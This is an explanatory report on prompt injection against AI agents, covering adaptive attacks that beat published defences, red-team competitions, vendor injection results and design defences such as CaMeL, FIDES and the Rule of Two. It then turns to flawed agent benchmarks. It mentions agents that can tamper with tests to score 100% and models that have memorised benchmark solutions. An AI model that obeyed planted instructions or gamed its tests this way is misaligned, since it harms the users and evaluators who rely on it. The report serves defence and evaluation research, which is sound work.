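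Most filters also look for instructions, so they largely miss false statements, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted criminal investigations. The invented approval from the airport supervisor would probably get past them. But false statements don't always work. The paper cites a test in which eight code-reviewing models did not significantly change their verdicts after reading planted comments that the code had already passed an audit.

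### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adjusted each attack to the defence and kept improving it with automated search, reinforcement learning or human effort. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

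Ten of the 12 were tested against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | over 90% |
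| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. In the adaptive tests, the attacker could keep revising an attack, so a 96% success rate means that an attack eventually worked in 96% of cases, not that 96% of individual attempts worked.

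A test with fixed attacks overstates protection because it uses attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers may have used the same or similar ones to build their defence. Passing shows only that the defence stops those attacks. In most of machine learning, a system that has learned its examples too closely still handles similar cases, but an attacker looks for different ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with reported attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

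The attackers in this study had plenty of computing power and could see each filter's confidence in its decisions, advantages that a dishonest customer might lack. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume a well-equipped attacker who knows the system, because otherwise a test measures the attacker's limits instead of the defence's strength. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

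People also did better than the automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore still fail against human attackers.

### Public competitions

The security company Gray Swan runs competitions in which anyone can try to hijack agents built on leading models. One ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and covered 22 models from eight developers, including some that were not yet on sale. The agents had simulated tools, and participants attacked them directly in chat and indirectly through planted text, without knowing which model they faced. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Anthropic's Claude models resisted best.

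*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of a later competition, which concentrated on indirect attacks that the user wouldn't notice. In 41 scenarios, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts worked, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

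Even at a 0.5% success rate, about 100 attacks would have succeeded against Opus 4.5 if participants had divided their attempts evenly among the models. The rates also depend on participants' choices, because someone who keeps attacking a difficult model without success lowers its rate.

The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. This avoids giving criminals attacks that work on the closed products. It also shows how misleading a fixed test can be, because any closed model from the competition would score perfectly on this set, even though people hijacked all of those models with other attacks.

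According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan now holds a competition every few months with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. It has also begun a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agent software that companies use. This should be closer to real conditions than simulated tools are.

### What developers report about their newest models

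OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results from a Gray Swan benchmark in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's version contains 1,810 attacks selected from the competitions of early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. The main result is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful actions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals.

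| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's card | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two results differ by seven percentage points, so the companies can't have tested it in quite the same way, and comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% is risky. The improvement within each card is clear, though, with Astra's rate less than a third of Sol's and Opus 5's less than half of Opus 4.8's. All of these attacks came from earlier competitions, so nobody had adapted them to Astra, which came out in September.

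Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions. GPT-5.6 was also weaker against indirect attacks than against user overrides, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

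Results for one model can vary even more between settings than between models. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, adds results for browser use:

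| Setting | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, one attempt, with extended thinking | 12.0% | 17.8% | 0.43% |
| Computer use, one attempt, without it | 14.4% | 20.0% | 0.39% |
| Browser use, model alone | 55.4% | 80.4% | 0.68% |
| Browser use, with added safeguards | 4.1% | 7.4% | 0% |

Opus 5 also had an injection success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A true rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes in a sample of that size.

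These results, which *Prompt Injection Robustness* takes from Anthropic, also show that a more capable model isn't always more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Opus 4.6, which belongs to a larger and generally stronger line of models. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than GPT-5.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models in 2025, had the worst record in the later competition. Mythos Preview was both more capable and far more resistant than Opus 4.6, but its resistance may come from better training against injection, and the tests don't separate the effect of training from that of capability.

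Added safeguards greatly reduced successful attacks in the browser. In another test, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5 on its own, 8.0% of attempts succeeded, compared with 1.4% with improved safeguards. Because these are rates per attempt, even 1.4% means an average of 1.4 successful attacks per environment.

### What happens when attackers try again

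An attacker needs only one success, so the pass@k formula applies. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At Astra's 0.21% failure rate on indirect attacks, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in about 330 independent attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares published results with what the single-attempt rate would imply if they were. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures are for computer use without added safeguards.

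| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | about 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | about 3% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine, the average is 1% per attempt. But after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 10% of scenarios, not the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance. Repeating an attack also adds little if the new attempt closely resembles the last one.

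Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can adjust the next attempt, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. A benchmark that draws 15 attacks from a fixed collection doesn't measure this. An attack that has worked once on the refund agent will also often keep working until somebody notices.

Safeguards help less against attackers who keep trying. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, they lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

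### Can more training attacks make a defence weaker?

Developers who train against automated attackers usually assume that finding more successful attacks leads to a better defence. A study by He and colleagues tested this with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, using each to attack two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

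The researchers then trained each model on each collection, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. They tested the results on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack that had played no part in the training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack:

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
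|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

This is weak evidence that a larger collection does harm. Three of the differences are only one or two tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith's collection was also only about 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so those two comparisons are a poor test of size. For Qwen3-4B, the larger collection did clearly worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages apply to known weak spots. The results do show that a large number of successful attacks doesn't guarantee a strong defence.

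He and colleagues suspect that the tools found a few techniques that worked and reused them with different wording. They used another model to help sort the attacks by technique, then checked how well these techniques explained attacks from a separate collection. For both tools, this coverage stopped improving early in the run, even as the number of successful attacks grew.

Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. The protected Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training,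 so the protection didn't come from refusing work.

### The average attack and the worst one

Attack success rates have fallen, at least on the developers' tests, but security specialists object that an average is the wrong measure because attackers don't pick attacks at random. If one attack in 1,000 reliably makes the refund agent pay and the rest fail, the average success rate is 0.1%, but any attacker who knows the working attack can use it to get a refund.

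*Render Before Reading* (2026) comes closer to measuring the worst case. It collected the attacks that three methods had found in a set of banking tasks, tried them all on six models, and counted a task as broken if any attack worked. This can break more tasks than the best single method does, because different attacks may break different tasks. The count is still only a lower limit on the worst case, since it leaves out attacks that nobody has found.

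Finding attacks wasn't very expensive either. Seven specialists spent 144 hours on the study, which cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, so each successful attack cost about $52.

A lower average success rate still helps the travel company, because many attackers will copy an attack from the internet and give up when it fails. The company can also make repeated attempts harder by blocking accounts that set off the filter. But if its agent uses a publicly available model, a serious attacker can rent the same model and practise on it privately. The attacker doesn't know the company's prompt or filter, so the practice won't be perfect, but after hundreds of failed attempts that the company never sees, they could still find one message that works.

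## Can system design make injected instructions harmless?

Training and filters are meant to stop a model from obeying planted commands. Developers can instead assume that some commands will fool the model, and build the surrounding software to limit the harm a fooled model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state this as a strict rule: once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They think a system could follow this rule even if its model remained easy to fool. They doubt that anyone will soon build a model that can't be fooled, since image-recognition researchers have worked on a similar problem for over a decade without solving it.

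### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An agent with all three can read the attacker's command, collect the data and send it to the attacker. If any one of them is missing, the theft fails. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to load an image from a web address or show the user a link, and either address can contain stolen data.

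Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such flaws, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The suppliers fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But when users connect tools from different sources themselves, often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), no single supplier controls the combination. Even one tool can supply all three abilities. GitHub's MCP tool could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

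### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta describes data theft, but a customer who tricks the refund agent into paying doesn't need any data to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. It allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

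If an agent needs all three, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to approve the agent's actions. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

The refund agent has all three properties. It reads customers' mail, has access to bookings and the payment system, and sends money and replies. To follow the rule, the travel company would have to give up one of them:

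| Property given up | What the agent could still do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Process refunds requested through a form with fixed choices | Reading customers' mail and attachments |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Answer general questions about fare rules | Looking up bookings and paying refunds |
| Changes and external communication | Draft refunds and replies for staff | Paying or replying on its own |

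Meta chooses the last option for a similar agent, a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private data. The user has to confirm every reservation or payment, and the assistant can't open web addresses it has constructed itself. Requiring confirmation would mean 500 approvals a day for the travel company, with the risk of approval fatigue. Meta acknowledges that the protection fails if people confirm warnings without reading them.

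An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first and lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Switching doesn't help with refunds, because the agent has to pay after reading the mail.

Meta cautions that the rule doesn't prevent what it considers less serious results of an injection, such as false information in a reply. Air Canada was held liable for false information, so the travel company might consider it more serious than Meta does.

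### Limiting what the agent can reach

The Rule of Two counts an agent's properties but doesn't measure how much damage each one allows. Security engineers also apply the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs for its task.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this principle to a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. The customer would have to log in before the chatbot acts, or the software would block access to other customers' data for the whole session. If the travel company did the same, a planted command couldn't make the agent reveal another passenger's booking, because the agent would have no access to it.

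With this and fixed rules on the amount and the card, a dishonest customer could gain no more from a ticket than its price. Honest customers lose almost nothing, since a legitimate refund never needs more access than this. Email is harder to handle because the sender hasn't logged in. If the company's mail server can confirm that the sender's address is genuine, the company could start a new session for each message and open only the bookings made from that address.

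A customer could still use a planted command to get a refund that the fare rules don't allow. To prevent that, the company has to keep the customer's text from influencing what the agent does.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea in CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025), where the first model writes a computer program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern code-then-execute.

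Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to handle the request in a certain message. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a list of tools, but not the message. It writes a program that opens the message, finds the booking number, looks up the booking, calculates the refund, pays it to the original card and sends a confirmation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program line by line, fetches the message without showing it to the planning model.
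3. The interpreter gives the message to the reading model and requests the booking number. If the message contains a planted command, only this model sees it.
4. The interpreter looks up the booking. It records that the number came from a customer's message and that the choice of booking depended on it.
5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the payment against the company's policy. For instance, the policy might require that the booking belongs to the sender, that the card number comes from the database and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid.
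6. If the payment meets the policy, the interpreter makes it and sends the confirmation. Otherwise it stops or refers the case to an employee.

Now suppose the message contains a command to pay a different card and forward the passenger list. The command may mislead the reading model, but the model can only return a wrong value in place of the booking number. No line of the program forwards a passenger list, and the card number comes from the database. If the reading model returns another passenger's booking number, the policy check stops the payment because the booking doesn't belong to the sender.

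This design restores much of the protection that parameterised queries give against SQL injection. The planning model finishes the program before any model reads the customer's text, and the text can only fill slots in the program. But a model still has to interpret the text to fill those slots, so an attacker can influence what it puts there.

### What an attacker can still change

The separation protects the choice and order of actions, but not all the information they use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. A command planted in the calendar can't add a recipient, because the program already specifies the boss's address, but it can change what the email says.

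If the travel company's fare rules allow an exception for illness, the program has to use the reading model to determine whether a medical letter qualifies. A forged letter or a command hidden in the letter could make the model return "yes". The interpreter would then pay a refund that the company doesn't owe, even though every part of the program worked as intended.

The protection also depends on the policy. If the company forgets to require that the booking belongs to the sender, the interpreter won't check whether it does. Limiting the agent to a few harmless-looking tools isn't enough either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine a command that finds files with one that moves them, and so put confidential documents on a public drive.

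The planning model also has to work from a trustworthy request. If it writes the program from a customer's chat messages, a malicious customer can ask for a different program. To prevent this, the company would have to base the program on its own instructions and give the customer's messages only to the reading model.

Another difficulty is that the right plan may depend on the message. A customer might want a refund for one trip and a new date for another, and complain about lost luggage. A program written in advance needs a branch for each kind of request, and somebody has to handle requests that fit none of them.

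### Microsoft's labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that better accommodates such tasks. Information-flow control means tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. CaMeL does this too, but FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time.

FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is labeled at least as strictly as each source. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

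Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the call.
- The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

If the model read a customer's mail directly, the first rule would block every later payment. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a list such as "refund", "date change" and "complaint". The company's policy can then let the planning model act on the answer, because an answer restricted this way can't contain a planted command. But it can still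 be wrong, as with the medical letter.

FIDES also doesn't prevent people from inferring private information from the agent's actions. If the refund agent contacts a hotel only when a passenger has a medical condition, the hotel can infer the condition from the contact, even if the message doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially bar the agent from any action outsiders can see once it might have read private data.

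### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Another 20 succeeded against a different defence, in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts. These counts exclude attacks that the researchers judged hadn't really succeeded. With policy checks, no attack succeeded, even against the ordinary agent. The security therefore came from the checks, and FIDES's other features let the agent do more work despite them.

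The researchers used a fixed set of attacks, which is less of a problem here than in tests of trained models because the policy check doesn't depend on wording, so rewording an attack wouldn't help. The trust labels are a bigger concern. AgentDojo doesn't include any, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and one wrongly trusted field could let an attack through.

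The checks also blocked much of the agents' normal work. The table shows the share of tasks they completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

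Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. But a company deciding whether to add this protection would compare FIDES with the unprotected agent, which completed 34 points more.

Better models can recover some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 was better at using the variables. Today's models are much stronger, so they would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables.

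They couldn't recover all of it, because the policy blocks some tasks by design. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and carry out its instructions, such as making a payment, but an attacker might have written the file. In about 44% of the banking tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Under this policy, even a perfect model could count on completing only the other 56% of the banking tasks, barely more than FIDES completed with GPT-4o. Restricting answers to fixed choices, which the tested version didn't do, might allow some of the remaining tasks.

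Hiding data can also make an agent's decisions worse. In one task, the user asked for a new password if any transaction was suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, and the model never looked at them. It judged one payment suspicious from its size and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the decision was partly a guess.

Each question to the separate model also takes time and uses more tokens, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to make the system efficient.

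### Six designs for narrower agents

CaMeL's approach is one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The table applies them to the refund agent:

| Pattern | How the refund agent could use it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before reading the mail | Change details passed to those tools |
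| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each message and returns only a category | Get their own message into the wrong category |
| Dual LLM | One model plans while another reads, and software passes values between them | Supply false values |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program in advance | Supply false values |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the customer's words once the model has turned them into a database query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply |

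For the furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an action selector and context minimisation. The software would compare each message with a list of approved requests and carry out the closest match. It would refuse an honest request that nobody had foreseen.

An email assistant would lose much less. Its owner might ask it to tell regular colleagues about a holiday, and it can plan that task before opening any mail. It still has to find the colleagues' addresses, but nothing in their messages should change the plan. With refunds, the customer's message is the request, so the agent can't plan much before reading it.

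The researchers think that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely ever to offer reliable guarantees. They designed their patterns to prevent an agent from attempting arbitrary tasks, which is a serious loss for an assistant that people buy to handle unexpected work. Willison adds that such designs are for developers and don't help users who combine tools themselves. He advises those users to avoid the trifecta.

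### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint advice on agents on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), whose six co-authoring agencies include the NCSC and the American National Security Agency, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access.

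In one of the agencies' scenarios, which resembles that of the travel company, a business lets an agent sort customer support requests and gives an outside scheduling component broad access without reviewing it properly. The system checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over the component, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the agencies recommend checking permissions at every request, using short-lived credentials and separating agents with different functions. They suggest separate Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator roles, much as CaMeL separates planning, reading and acting.

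They also want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions these are, because an agent that decided for itself could be manipulated into skipping approval. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations back to this advice and mentioned ways to interrupt or halt an agent as a possible safeguard.

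The advice is not binding, but a company that followed it literally could hardly let an agent pay refunds on its own, because passenger records and payments are sensitive. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions. For example, the travel company could put a refund button on its website for tickets that are always refundable, which would not need a language model.

Some agent software already restricts what a fooled model can access, though users may have to turn the protection on. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post by the security company Sophos, reports that the agent software OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, which limits their access to files and other programs. OpenClaw's documentation calls this "not a perfect security boundary". A container also wouldn't stop the refund agent from misusing its payment tool, which it needs for its job.

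### Is this a clean fix?

For a narrow agent, system design can block a harmful action however persuasive the attack is or however often it is repeated, which training and filters can't do. If the program has no step that forwards the passenger list, an attacker can't make the agent forward it, even with a thousand more attempts. This protection depends on the software having no bugs and on the labels and policies being right, and it doesn't cover false claims that the company can't check.

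The travel company could therefore divide its refunds according to the information they depend on. If its own records are enough to decide a refund, the agent can find the booking and ordinary software can decide whether to pay. If the refund depends on a medical letter or a promise made at the airport, an employee should decide. Suppose a fifth of the 500 daily requests need an employee. Staff would then review 100 requests instead of 500 and could spend more time on each. But the agent would handle only the kinds of refund the company had planned for, and somebody would have to write and test new policies before it could also change travel dates.

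## What does an agent's benchmark score measure?

A travel company that wants to know how often an agent will get refunds wrong needs a test that counts the mistakes correctly. Counting mistakes is fairly easy with multiple-choice questions, because a program can compare each answer with a key. To test the refund agent, developers have to build an imitation airline with bookings, fare rules, working tools and a simulated customer. The agent can look up a booking by number or by name, ask its questions in any order and word its reply in many ways. No answer key could list every acceptable way to handle the request, so the grader checks something simpler, such as the final state of the database.

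A fault in any of these parts changes the score. A good agent fails if the search on the imitation booking site breaks down, and a bad agent passes if the grader checks too little.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the developers want to test.
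- Outcome validity: the grader passes an attempt if, and only if, the agent completed the task.

A refund task lacks task validity if the booking is missing from the database, or if the agent can open a file that contains the correct refund amount. It lacks outcome validity if the grader checks only the amount and so marks a refund to the wrong card as correct.

The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Developers who follow it clear leftover data between tasks, keep the agent away from the answers and look into odd results from trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, they may be using a shortcut. The checklist also covers what developers should report, such as known faults and statistical uncertainty.

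Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, for example because the customer wants to change a ticket that allows no changes. The agent should recognise this and refuse, and a real customer would at least expect an explanation. But the grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes these tasks. Such an agent scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

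The researchers found large errors in other benchmarks too:

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Programming | Agents can tamper with the tests | 100% is possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
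| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operating a computer | Changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in a log without checking that the database had carried it out. This error had inflated scores by about 33 percentage points.

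### Errors in both directions

Faults in a benchmark can make weak agents look better and strong agents look worse. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a later version of τ-bench, shows both effects. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under the original scoring and 28.7% under the corrected scoring. Strong models scored substantially higher on the repaired tasks than on the originals, some of which no model could pass. Scores on tasks that needed no repair tended to be lower in Japanese, so the change of language doesn't explain the strong models' gain.

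*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a grader that marked a correct answer wrong. A customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made all the right changes to the database and answered $708, since the remaining reservations cost $402 and $306. The grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled trips.

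Grading against a fixed target is objective, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, but the verdict is still wrong if the target is wrong.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of agents' runs on the airline tasks instead of relying on scores. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the agents' pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, look nearly 50% worse than it should have.

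Measures of consistency are especially sensitive to faulty tasks. Suppose the simulated customer gives the wrong booking number in 20% of runs. A perfect agent would average 80% on that task, but its pass^5 would be only 33%. A company might reject the agent as inconsistent even though the simulated customer caused the failures.

Reading the records can also reveal serious mistakes behind an ordinary failure. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

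### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Developers have examined coding benchmarks more closely than most other benchmarks, and have repeatedly found faults in tests that experts had already checked. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the problem report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, or change to the code. The grader then runs tests that the agent doesn't see. Some accompanied the original fix, and older ones check whether everything else still works.

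Some of these tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems. Three engineers checked each one independently. OpenAI published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress in coding.

By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. The company took 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each of them. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

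- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, they imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

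The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the leading models were already near that limit.

Models could exceed that limit if they had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the parameter's name and the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description.

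Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Memorised solutions could have produced the whole rise, though this doesn't prove that they did. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Patches that pass but aren't ready to use

OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, so the audit was suited to finding tests that reject good patches. Finding tests that accept bad patches requires examining the patches that pass.

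METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this with maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. So if a similar agent scored 60% on the benchmark, maintainers might accept its patches for only about 30% of the problems.

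METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Some of the rejected patches might have needed only small changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write better code. But a company that expected to use every passing patch without review would have overestimated these agents.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

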